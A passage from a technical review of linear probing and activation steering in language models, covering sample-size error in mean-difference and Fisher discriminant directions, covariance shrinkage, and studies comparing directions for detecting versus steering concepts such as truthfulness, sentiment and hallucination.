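The evidence from language models is weaker. An attempt in *MidSteer* to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the symmetric swap lowered it only to 0.344. Helpfulness stayed at 0.117, so the edit reduced the source concept without increasing the target. The edit also multiplied the change in the formula by 5, whereas the theorem describes a multiple of 1. The ordinary steering used for comparison subtracted a multiple of each activation's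 projection onto δ, so the results do not show whether *MidSteer* works better than adding δ.

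## How many samples each estimate needs

The theorems about editing and erasing assume the group means and covariances are known, but a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of activations. For example, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 contrast pairs for each direction. Whether 50 pairs are enough depends on how much the activations vary, and estimating w generally takes far more data than estimating δ.

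### The error in a difference of means

Suppose that each group contains n independent activations with within-class covariance Σ. The sample mean of a group then varies around the true mean with covariance Σ/n. The errors in the two means are independent, so their covariances add, and the estimate δ̂ varies around δ with covariance 2Σ/n. Adding up the variances of all the coordinates gives the expected squared length of the error:

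E|δ̂ − δ|² = 2 trace(Σ)/n

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, which is the total variance within a group. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the error is usually almost perpendicular to δ, so by Pythagoras's theorem

cos(δ̂, δ) ≈ |δ| / √(|δ|² + 2 trace(Σ)/n)

Suppose activations have 4,096 uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1 within each group, and the true difference in means, δ, has length 4. Projecting onto δ puts the group means 4 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them classifies 98% of activations correctly. With 100 samples per group, the difference-in-means estimate of δ has an expected squared error of 2 × 4,096/100 ≈ 82, about five times the squared length of δ, which is 16.

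| Samples per group | Typical length of error | Cosine with δ | Separation in training data | Separation in new data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.40 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.81 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 97% |

Both separations are in standard deviations along δ̂. With 100 samples, the typical error in each coordinate of δ̂ is 0.14, but the errors across all 4,096 coordinates form a vector longer than δ. Adding this δ̂ to an activation would move it by 9.9, more than twice the length of δ and mostly in irrelevant directions.

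### Uneven variance, pairs and repeated questions

The formula depends on the total variance, not the number of coordinates. In real activations, most of the variance lies in a few dimensions, which can make the estimate better or worse. If most coordinates barely vary and the total is 400 instead of 4,096, 100 samples per group give a cosine of 0.82. But adding one coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 raises the total from 4,096 to 14,096 and lowers the cosine from 0.40 to 0.23. Dropping that coordinate would bring the cosine back to 0.40, provided that δ has no component along it. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the noise in mean differences between correct and incorrect reasoning to outlier dimensions of this kind.

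With contrast pairs, the errors in the two means are correlated. For n pairs, the expected squared error of the difference in means is the total variance of the differences within pairs, divided by n. If partners have a correlation of 0.8 in every coordinate, this error is a fifth of what it would be without the correlation, so 100 pairs give the same expected error as 500 unrelated activations per group. The differences also tend to vary in more directions than the activations do, as *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) found in all 21 combinations of model and target that it compared. Dropping a few outlier dimensions may therefore help less with pairs.

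Samples that share a question improve an estimate less than independent samples do. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures how tightly the differences from one question cluster compared with the whole set, and reports that this predicts how well a single vector steers. Suppose a researcher has 500 differences, 25 from each of 20 questions, and differences from the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The expected squared error is then 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13 times that of 500 independent differences, or about the same as that of 38 independent ones. Adding new questions would improve the estimate more than adding more variations on the same 20.

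### How quickly steering vectors settle

The same reasoning predicts how many pairs a steering vector needs. Suppose that a typical difference within a pair is r times as long as δ. The noise in one difference then has a squared length of (r² − 1)|δ|², and after averaging n pairs,

cos(δ̂, δ) ≈ 1 / √(1 + (r² − 1)/n)

In Braun's experiments, r was about 2 for the behaviours easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. By the formula, a cosine of 0.95 requires about 28 pairs for r = 2 and 139 for r = 4.

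Braun also measured convergence directly. For each of his 36 behaviours, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Vectors for behaviours that were easier to steer generally converged faster, as the formula predicts.

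These cosines are slightly too high because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even if δ were zero, an average of 100 of the pairs would have a cosine of about √(100/500) = 0.45 with the average of all 500. Correcting for the overlap makes little difference here, since a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.93 with the true δ.

Some prompts needed far less data. When the prompts contained instructions to show or avoid the behaviour and the model wrote the answer itself, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most behaviours. But every pair contained the same contrast between instructions, so the vector could be a precise estimate of that contrast rather than of the behaviour.

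### Separation by chance

If the two groups in the 4,096-dimensional example have no true difference, δ̂ consists entirely of sampling error. With 100 samples per group, its length is still about 9.1, and the standard deviation within each group along it is about 1. The training groups are therefore about 9 standard deviations apart along δ̂, and the training AUROC is nearly 1, even though the direction does not separate the groups in new data.

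This happens because each activation is included in its own group's mean, with a weight of one hundredth. An activation's squared distance from the common mean is about 4,096, so its inclusion adds about 41 to its dot product with δ̂ in one group and subtracts about 41 in the other. Dividing by the length of δ̂ puts the two groups 4.5 standard deviations on either side of the middle.

If the variances are unequal, the separation by chance is about √(2m/n), where m is the effective number of dimensions:

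m = trace(Σ)² / trace(Σ²)

The effective dimension m equals the number of coordinates when all the variances are equal, and is much smaller when a few directions contain most of the variance. With m = 50 and n = 100, chance alone separates the training groups by about one standard deviation. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), for example, measures separation by projecting the training activations onto their own mean difference, so two layers with the same true separation could get different scores if their effective dimensions differ.

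A trained linear classifier can separate randomly labeled activations even better. Giving 200 activations any chosen scores requires satisfying 200 equations, and in this space the classifier has 4,096 weights and a threshold to adjust. Unless some activations are duplicates or otherwise redundant, it can fit every possible labeling perfectly.

### Checks on new, shuffled and divided data

The simplest remedy is to test the direction on data that wasn't used to choose it. Researchers should make every choice that uses the labels, including which layer to use, on the training data alone. They should also keep variations on one question on the same side of the split, because a direction that fits one variation may fit the others for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the example with a true difference of length 4 and 100 samples per group, the separation would be 1.6 standard deviations on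 held-out data, compared with 9.9 on the training data.

Researchers can also check a result by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis many times. The real result should stand out from the shuffled ones. With contrast pairs, they swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs to preserve the pairing. In the same example, the real δ̂ has a length of about 9.9, while shuffled labels give about 9.1, typically varying by only 0.1. The test would easily detect that the groups differ even though δ̂ is 66 degrees from δ, because detecting a difference takes much less data than finding its direction.

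To check the direction itself, the researcher can divide the data into random halves, compute a mean difference from each, and measure the cosine c between them. Each half has twice the squared error of the full sample, so in the example c is only about 0.09 with 100 samples per group, 0.49 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 10,000. The cosine between the estimate from all the data and the true δ is then approximately

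√(2c / (1 + c))

For c = 0.49 this gives 0.81, as in the table. The check covers sampling error only, since both halves contain the same confounds.

### Why the covariance is harder to estimate

Linear discriminant analysis needs Σ⁻¹ as well as δ. The estimate Σ̂ comes from the deviations of the 2n activations from their group means, and these deviations span at most 2n − 2 dimensions. With 100 samples per group, Σ̂ therefore has zero variance in at least 3,898 of the 4,096 dimensions, so it has no inverse. Fisher's criterion is also infinite on the training data along the part of δ̂ that lies in those dimensions.

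The estimate of w can still be poor when there are enough samples to invert Σ̂. With 3,000 samples per group in the example, the variances that Σ̂ assigns to its principal axes range from about 0.03 to 3.3, although every true variance is 1. Inverting Σ̂ therefore gives the axis with the smallest estimated variance about 110 times the weight of the axis with the largest, when the two should be weighted equally. By a standard result on large random matrices, the cosine between the estimated w and the true w is about 0.52 here, compared with 0.92 for δ̂. With 10,000 samples per group, the cosines are 0.87 for the estimated w and 0.98 for δ̂.

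The example is unfavourable to LDA because the true covariance is spherical, so w and δ have the same direction and estimating the correction only adds error. If the noise is strongly correlated, a rough correction can still be better than none.

### Ignoring the correlations

The diagonal discriminant avoids inverting the full matrix by ignoring the correlations. In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) proved that this can be much better than full LDA. They considered two Gaussian groups with the same covariance and compared each method's worst error over a range of possible means and covariances, keeping the variance in every direction between fixed positive limits.

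When Σ̂ has no inverse, LDA can use the Moore–Penrose inverse, which inverts Σ̂ only in the directions in which the sample varies and ignores the rest. With this inverse, the worst-case error of LDA tends to 50%, the same as guessing, as the ratio of dimensions to samples goes to infinity. Considering a spherical covariance is enough to prove this. In that case, the sample varies only within a random subspace, which contains very little of δ. If the subspace has 198 of 4,096 dimensions, it contains about 5% of the squared length of δ on average.

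The diagonal rule has a better guarantee. Let c be the smallest possible separation between the groups along the true w, in standard deviations, and let κ be the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If the logarithm of the number of dimensions grows more slowly than the number of samples, the worst-case error tends to

1 − Φ(c√κ / (1 + κ))

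where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For c = 4, the best possible error is 2.3%, and the guarantee is 13% for κ = 10 and 24% for κ = 30. Bickel and Levina estimated κ at about 30 for a set of gene measurements from leukaemia patients, and there the diagonal rule did much better than LDA in practice.

The guarantee weakens when many coordinates rise and fall together. If every pair of 4,096 coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, κ is about 456 and the guaranteed error is 43%. Bickel and Levina point out that with equal correlations like these, the worst-case error of the diagonal rule also tends to 50% as the number of dimensions grows.

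Their theorem also assumes that the size of the means decreases along the coordinates in a known way, which lets the researcher shrink the noisiest parts of the estimated means. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) shows that with ordinary sample means, errors in the means alone can make the diagonal rule no better than guessing, unless the squared distance between the groups grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of dimensions to samples. For the running example with 100 samples per group, the paper's formula gives an error of 21%, which matches the 79% accuracy in the table.

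Fan and Fan recommend keeping only the coordinates with the largest differences relative to their noise. This works well if most of the difference is concentrated in a few coordinates, as may be true of genes in a tumour. There is less reason to expect such concentration in the residual stream, where the axes are largely arbitrary.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is a compromise between trusting Σ̂ and ignoring it. The ridge version adds a positive constant λ to the variance in every direction:

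w = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ δ̂

Here I is the identity matrix, and the sum always has an inverse. When λ is close to zero and Σ̂ is invertible, w is close to the ordinary LDA direction, and when λ is very large, w points along δ̂. In the example with estimated variances from 0.03 to 3.3, setting λ = 1 reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest weights from 110 to about 4.

The Ledoit–Wolf method instead takes a weighted average of Σ̂ and a spherical covariance with the same total variance:

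Σ̂ₛ = (1 − s)Σ̂ + s v I

where v is the average variance per coordinate. It calculates s from the data. If zᵢ is the i-th activation minus its mean, and N is the number of activations,

s = min{1, (1/N²) Σᵢ |zᵢzᵢᵀ − Σ̂|² / |Σ̂ − vI|²}

In this formula, Σᵢ denotes a sum over i, and |·|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator estimates the sampling error in Σ̂, and the denominator measures how far Σ̂ is from spherical. If sampling error can explain the whole distance, s is close to 1 and the method returns a direction close to that of δ̂. If the distance is much larger than the error, s is small and the method leaves Σ̂ mostly unchanged.

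For s below 1, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage gives the same direction as ridge with λ = sv/(1 − s), so the methods differ only in how they set the amount of shrinkage. Ledoit–Wolf minimises the expected error in the estimated covariance matrix, which may not give the best classifier. A researcher with enough data can instead choose the λ that gives the most accurate classifier on held-out examples.

### Detecting hallucinations

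In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared several of these estimates on the same activations. They used three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. The examples were factual or hallucinated texts that the models read but had not written. For each of the nine model-dataset pairs, they took last-token activations at the best layer and tested each method with five-fold cross-validation.

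| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto δ̂ | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing δ̂ | 0.499 |

Once δ̂ is removed, the training groups have equal means, so by the LEACE theorem a linear classifier can learn only noise from them. The result in the last row should therefore be close to 0.5 for any two groups, so it doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a single mean shift dominates the signal.

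The eight-point example has the same pattern. Removing δ leaves only the second coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.5, yet adding that coordinate to the first raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 1. Likewise, the rise from 0.834 to 0.952 shows that directions other than δ̂ help detect hallucinations, even though they are useless to a linear classifier on their own. A small neural network trained on the unaltered activations provides better evidence that the signal is simple. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of that of penalised logistic regression in every combination, so nonlinear structure added almost nothing.

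Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between projection onto δ̂ and penalised logistic regression. This improvement measures how much a covariance correction helps, because projecting onto δ̂ involves no covariance estimate. Lee and colleagues instead attribute this share of the gap to the difficulty of estimating the covariance. The improvement does show that the correction is worth making with a few thousand examples if the researcher uses shrinkage.

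The improvement from the penalty is better evidence of estimation error, but it is also hard to interpret. The penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952, but the gain was largest on the dataset with 20,000 examples, where estimation should have been easiest. Another table in the paper gives 0.950, not 0.928, for logistic regression described as unregularised. Whitening the activations before penalised logistic regression lowered the AUROC to 0.790, which is a clearer sign of estimation error. In the original coordinates, a classifier needs large weights to use directions with little variance, and the penalty discourages large weights. Whitening stretches those directions, including the noise in them, so the classifier can use them with smaller weights.

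With up to about 200 examples, a classifier restricted to three directions, the first of them δ̂, did better than logistic regression fitted to all the coordinates. Logistic regression did better with 500 or more.

To check for chance, Lee and colleagues also shuffled the labels, which gave an AUROC of 0.500 on held-out data. They then divided the questions in the TruthfulQA dataset into two sets with different categories. The mean differences from these sets had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.849, compared with only 0.116 between datasets. Sampling error can't explain such a large drop. Lee and colleagues suggest that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, but differences in format could also explain the drop, because the two TruthfulQA sets share a format.

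The direction also failed to carry over to text a model wrote itself. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a classifier for ready-made TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but projecting the model's own answers onto the mean difference from the ready-made ones gave 0.477. The two kinds of answers had almost perpendicular mean differences, with a cosine similarity of −0.095. Adding more ready-made answers would make their mean difference more precise, but would not bring it closer to the one from the model's own answers.

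## Whether the best direction for reading is also the best for changing a model

Many researchers use w to detect a property and δ to produce it in the model. They think w detects better because it cancels the scatter within groups, and δ is better for changing the model because it is the change that separates the groups. Others use a single direction for both, either w or one learned by a classifier.

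The two views imply different things about how the later layers read an activation. Suppose that the behaviour depends on a linear score β·x, so the best push is along β, as in the theorems about editing. The covariance within groups affects how well a direction v detects the property, but not how far a push along v moves the score, which depends on β·v. If the later layers weight the activation as a good linear classifier would, β lies along w, and the same direction is best for detecting the property and changing the behaviour. If β lies along δ, w is still the best detector, but pushing along it has a weak effect when the angle between w and δ is large.

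### A family of directions from w to δ

Sadeghi and Becker tested where between the two directions each job works best. They used the family

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

and scaled each direction to length 1. This is the ridge form of shrinkage, which approaches δ as λ grows. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate, because τ is about 0.01 in one of their models and several thousand in another.

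For the eight points, τ is 4.5 and w_λ points along (4 + λ, −4). The last two columns of the table give the effect of a push of length 1 if the behaviour depends on the first coordinate, x₁, and if it depends on x₁ − x₂.

| λ | Angle from δ | AUROC | Effect on x₁ | Effect on x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| τ | 25° | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| 10τ | 5° | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
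| Infinite | 0° | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

The best direction for reading is at λ = 0 in both cases, but the best directions for changing the model are at opposite ends of the family. A researcher cannot tell which case applies from the activations alone, and so has to intervene on the model.

In a real model, w_λ usually does not approach w as λ approaches zero. Sadeghi and Becker estimated Σ from 2,944 answers or 1,000 reviews, which is fewer examples than coordinates. The formula multiplies the component of δ along each principal axis by 1/(e + λ), where e is the within-group sample variance on that axis. As λ approaches zero, the axes with no sample variance dominate, and w_λ approaches the direction of the part of δ that lies along them. The best detector therefore probably has an intermediate λ.

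### Comparing pushes with equal side effects

The three models were LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For each model, Sadeghi and Becker computed directions for truthfulness and sentiment at 13 values of λ, from τ/1000 to 1000τ, and also included δ itself. They tested every direction on questions and reviews that they had not used to compute it.

For truthfulness, they measured how much a push raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "awful". Both measures can increase without the model choosing a different answer.

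They compared the directions at the same side effect, K. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push on 200 neutral sentences. For a small push of length a along v,

K ≈ ½a² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions on neutral text are to each direction. If K is fixed, the effect on the behaviour is greatest when v maximises (β·v)² / (vᵀFv). This is Fisher's criterion with β in place of δ and F in place of Σ, so if F is invertible the best push is along F⁻¹β. Even with a linear readout, then, the best push at a fixed side effect could be δ, w or neither.

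The pushes were small, with K between 0.001 and 0.003. When Sadeghi and Becker read their curves again at levels from a quarter to four times as high, the best steering direction still had a λ of at least 3τ for every model and concept. Researchers who want an obvious change in the text often push harder than this.

### Where each job worked best

The table lists the values of λ whose results were within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the effect of δ, first in the main experiments and then in a control where the probe and the push used more closely matched texts.

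| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ, main | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
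| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six rows, the best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best direction for reading was. This is good evidence against using the best detector for steering without testing it, but weaker evidence that δ is the best direction for steering. In the main experiments, no direction steered truthfulness clearly better than δ. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on half of the test data, and the resulting direction steered 27–56% more strongly than δ on the other half.

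In Gemma, δ hardly separates the groups, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet adding it changes the model's behaviour about as much as in the other models. It would therefore have been a mistake here to discard δ because it classifies poorly.

A simple calculation predicts much of the pattern. If a push affects the behaviour only through its component along δ, the effect of w_λ relative to δ is the cosine similarity between them, multiplied by the ratio of the push length along w_λ to the push length along δ that has the same side effect. At λ = τ, the cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46, and pushes along w_λ could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. For truthfulness in LLaMA at 10τ, the predicted and measured relative effects were both 0.74.

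The prediction was too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where the best directions beat δ by more than expected, so something perpendicular to δ must also change the sentiment of the output. In Gemma it was too low for both concepts. For truthfulness at 10τ, for example, the prediction was 0.53 and the measured value was 1.07. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's δ that helps with neither reading nor steering. Removing part of it would improve the direction for both, which may be why some covariance correction helps in Gemma.

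### What changes with the text, the layer and the kind of push

The advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment came largely from a mismatch between the text used to compute the directions and the text used for steering. In the main experiments, the researchers computed the directions from up to 120 words of each review but steered after 24 words and the closing phrase. When they used the short text for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

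For truthfulness, the matched version removed an instruction to answer only when certain. This made little difference in LLaMA or Qwen. In Gemma, it cut the effect of δ to a third, and the direction at τ, which was the good detector, then steered 30% more strongly than δ. Steering still peaked at a higher λ than reading. A comparison of only these two directions could therefore favour either one, depending on the prompt.

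The choice of layer matters more for steering than for reading. In LLaMA, the best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, but the effect of a push along δ on the answer fell from 0.455 to 0.011, even though the push at layer 28 had a larger side effect than the one at the main layer. A researcher who chose the layer by AUROC could easily conclude that a direction does not steer the model when it would at a different layer.

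Across ten depths, two concepts and three models, the best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best direction for reading was in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was an early layer where steering with δ had no effect. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction sometimes steered better than δ. At layer 18 of LLaMA its effect was 57% larger, but the effect of δ there was less than half its effect at the main layer.

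Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations towards a direction, which leaves their length unchanged. With this method, an intermediate direction steered truthfulness 73% more strongly than δ in LLaMA and 40% more strongly in Qwen. But the method rotates some activations further than others, according to a gate that depends on the direction. For a LLaMA direction at 10τ, the gate was open about twice as far on the test questions as on neutral text, while for δ it was open almost equally on both. Steering with the intermediate direction therefore rotated activations further on the test questions for the same measured side effect, so this result does not show that the direction itself is better.

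### Moving directions between models

Detectors and pushes also transfer differently from one model to another. Suppose a linear map M, fitted on neutral text, predicts model B's activations from model A's. Moving A's activation by δ moves the prediction for B by Mδ, so Mδ is the push to use in B. Transferring a detector w from A to B requires a map N that predicts A's activations from B's. For an activation x in B, the score is w·(Nx) = (Nᵀw)·x, so the detector to use in B is Nᵀw. As described earlier, δ and w also transform differently under a change of coordinates.

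Transferring a direction between models by the wrong rule can remove most of its usefulness. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred detectors into Gemma by the rule for pushes, the detectors had at most 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own. When they transferred Gemma's δ to other models by the rule for detectors, it hardly steered them. When they used the rule for pushes instead, it had 62–81% of the effect of those models' own δ.

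Even with the right rules, steering transferred less well than detection. δ kept 44–93% of its steering effect, while the detectors kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, and δ did worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because AUROC can stay close to 1 even when the groups become considerably less separated. When separation is measured in standard deviations between the groups, the detectors kept 65–79% of it and did better than δ in nine comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which could weaken the steering effect. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only three models.

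### Perfect detection and failed control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a group difference is easy to read but adding it backfires. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a logistic regression probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 in leave-one-out testing. The probe could have relied on spelling, since invented names may look unusual, but one attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

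Without intervention, the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding δ, the mean for invented things minus the mean for real ones, made it refuse less often. The researchers built a second detector by subtracting the model's average output vector for confident opening words from its average for cautious ones. Adding this vector in the last six layers cut made-up answers to about 40%, and the model still refused no questions about real things.

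They explain this by the angles between the directions. They built a control direction by subtracting the output vectors for compliant words from those for refusal words, and found that it was nearly perpendicular to both detectors. Its cosine similarity was −0.06 with δ and 0.12 with the detector made from output vectors. The similarity with the output-vector detector ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, which they take as a consistent sign that detection and control are separate.

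The word lists can explain much of that consistency. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", but they give "It" opposite signs. If all the output vectors had equal length and were perpendicular, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. A positive cosine across models is therefore weak evidence about how they represent uncertainty.

Galeone and colleagues also report a behaviour that one vector can both detect and change. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped its answer in code marks. The output vector for an opening brace minus the one for the code mark separated wrapped from unwrapped answers, and adding it removed the marks every time. This is expected in the last layers, where a vector built from the output weights of two competing tokens should both predict and change the choice between them. The mean difference between activations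 with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to this vector. The researchers conclude that the angle between a detector and a control direction does not predict whether steering will work.

They then rotated the second detector by 15 degrees towards the control direction. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. These results show that the rotated vector works, but they don't show that the rotation helped. The only comparison of angles used 20 invented things, and the unrotated detector produced 17 refusals while the rotated one produced 18.

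### Sorting by the question or by the answer

A simpler explanation for the failure of δ is that recognising an invented name and refusing to answer are different properties. Galeone and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the thing named existed, and the model usually answered both kinds. Most of the activations in the "invented" group therefore came just before a made-up answer. Adding the mean difference could make the model more likely to do what it usually does with invented names, which is to make up an answer.

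An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker supports this explanation. They grouped their quiz questions by the model's own answers. The models often responded "I don't know", so abstentions made up between 68% and 92% of the group without a correct answer. Here δ contains the difference between abstaining and answering, and adding it increased abstention.

| Model | Rise along δ | Rise along the best detector | Rise along a random direction |
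|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 44 | 32 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 28 | 9 |
| Gemma | 18 | 18 | 1 |

The table gives percentage points of abstention at equal side effects, on questions that the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently. On wrong answers that the model repeated at least four times in five samples, δ raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points. Steering with the best detector worked about as well as steering with δ in two of the three models, so the gap between the best directions for reading and for changing the model is small for this concept. The models and prompts differ from those in the Norlandia experiment, and nobody has compared the two ways of sorting on the same questions.

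### Steering with a Fisher direction

Wang and colleagues, who blamed outlier dimensions for noise in mean differences, used w for steering in DynaSteer, a method meant to improve step-by-step mathematical reasoning. To label a sentence in an unfinished solution, they let the model complete the solution several times. They kept the sentence as a positive example if every completion was correct and as a negative one if every completion was wrong. They then grouped the differences between positive and negative examples with k-means and computed Σ⁻¹δ within each cluster, using the outputs of selected attention heads. These outputs have far fewer coordinates than the residual stream, which makes Σ easier to estimate.

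When the model is unsure while writing a sentence, DynaSteer discards the sentence and writes it again with a push. The strength of the push for each cluster is

η = α tanh(max{0, (m − w·x)/s})

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the positive examples' scores. An activation that already scores at least m receives no push from that cluster, and one far below m receives almost the full strength, α.

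With Qwen3-1.7B, replacing w with δ lowered the scores on all five tests:

| Test | No steering | DynaSteer with δ | DynaSteer with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79.6 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 69.2 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 65.2 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 50.3 | 52.9 | 54.5 |

The advantage of w is consistent but small. It amounts to two more correct answers out of 40 on AMC23 and 11 more out of 500 on MATH500.

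This result is compatible with the finding that δ works better for steering, because DynaSteer uses the same vector to set both the strength and the direction of the push. With δ, sentences leading to a correct answer were pushed 39% as strongly as those leading to a wrong one, and w reduced this overlap. The better scores with w could therefore come entirely from better detection. Setting the strength with w and pushing along δ would separate the two effects. The comparison also did not equalise side effects.

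### An image generator and one breed of dog

Another result in favour of a learned direction comes from a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, wanted to make the model produce images of a chosen class without retraining it. They trained a nonlinear classifier on the model's activations, then steered the model using the directions in which small changes most affected the classifier's output.

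An independent classifier recognised the breed in 6.2% of the images of a kuvasz, a large white dog, made with the difference in means, and in 30.5% of those made with the learned direction. The mean-difference images also repeated much the same standing pose. The researchers subtracted the mean of all the data instead of the mean of the other classes, but as long as the data include the class, this changes only the vector's length.

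The gap is large but the test is narrow. It covers one class, the hardest of the four ImageNet classes in the main experiments, and the learned direction is not w. The researchers connect the two through a simplified model. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the ideal classifier's output changes fastest along Σ⁻¹δ. After the addition of noise with variance σ² per coordinate, measured relative to the signal, this becomes

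(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹δ

which is the same family of directions with λ = σ². Adding noise to the data therefore moves the best detector towards δ. The proof applies to images, and extends to activations only if they are approximately Gaussian too. Even then, it describes the best detector, and the kuvasz result is the only evidence in this comparison that such a direction is also a better push.

The tasks also differ. To produce a recognisable breed, a push must give an image many features at once, over many rounds of noise removal. A push that changes the odds of "great" against "awful" has much less to do. A direction could do well at one task and badly at the other, so neither result shows which direction is better in general.

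### Prompts, autoencoders and scoring

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and scored detection and steering separately. Methods that use the model's activations, including the difference in means, did best at detection. Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the difference in means and the trained probe detect about equally well in these tests but have different effects when used as interventions.

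That result fits the difference between reading a model and changing it. When two groups are far apart, very different directions can have nearly the same detection score. For Gaussian groups, separations of 4 and 6 standard deviations both give an AUROC above 0.99. Two directions with these separations could still be far from parallel and have very different effects when used to change the model.

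The ranking may also depend on the concepts and the data. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes *AxBench*'s conclusion about autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines at steering. It used *AxBench*'s ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, with labeled data from Stack Exchange forums. This dispute doesn't concern the advantage of prompting, which Shafran and colleagues also found when they steered with centroids. For a concept that is easy to put into words, a vector has to offer something else, such as working when the researcher can't control the prompt.

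The rule for scoring a text can matter as much as the direction. *AxBench* scores every token and keeps the highest score. When Sadeghi and Becker applied this rule to their directions, computed from last tokens, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.10 for truthfulness and by 0.04 to 0.08 for sentiment. AUROCs from studies with different scoring rules are therefore not directly comparable. The losses do not show that the rule is bad, because it might work better with a direction computed from all the tokens.

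### Reading data of a different kind

The two-channel example showed that a change in covariance can make δ the better detector. There is little evidence that this happens often in language models, because when Marks and Tegmark used δ to read data unlike their training data, their mean-difference probes generalised no better than logistic regression.

Newer results do not favour δ either. When Sadeghi and Becker moved detectors between models, those with λ between τ and 10τ transferred well. Although δ is less sensitive to changes in covariance, Gemma's δ reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in the other two models, mainly because it already separated the groups poorly in Gemma.

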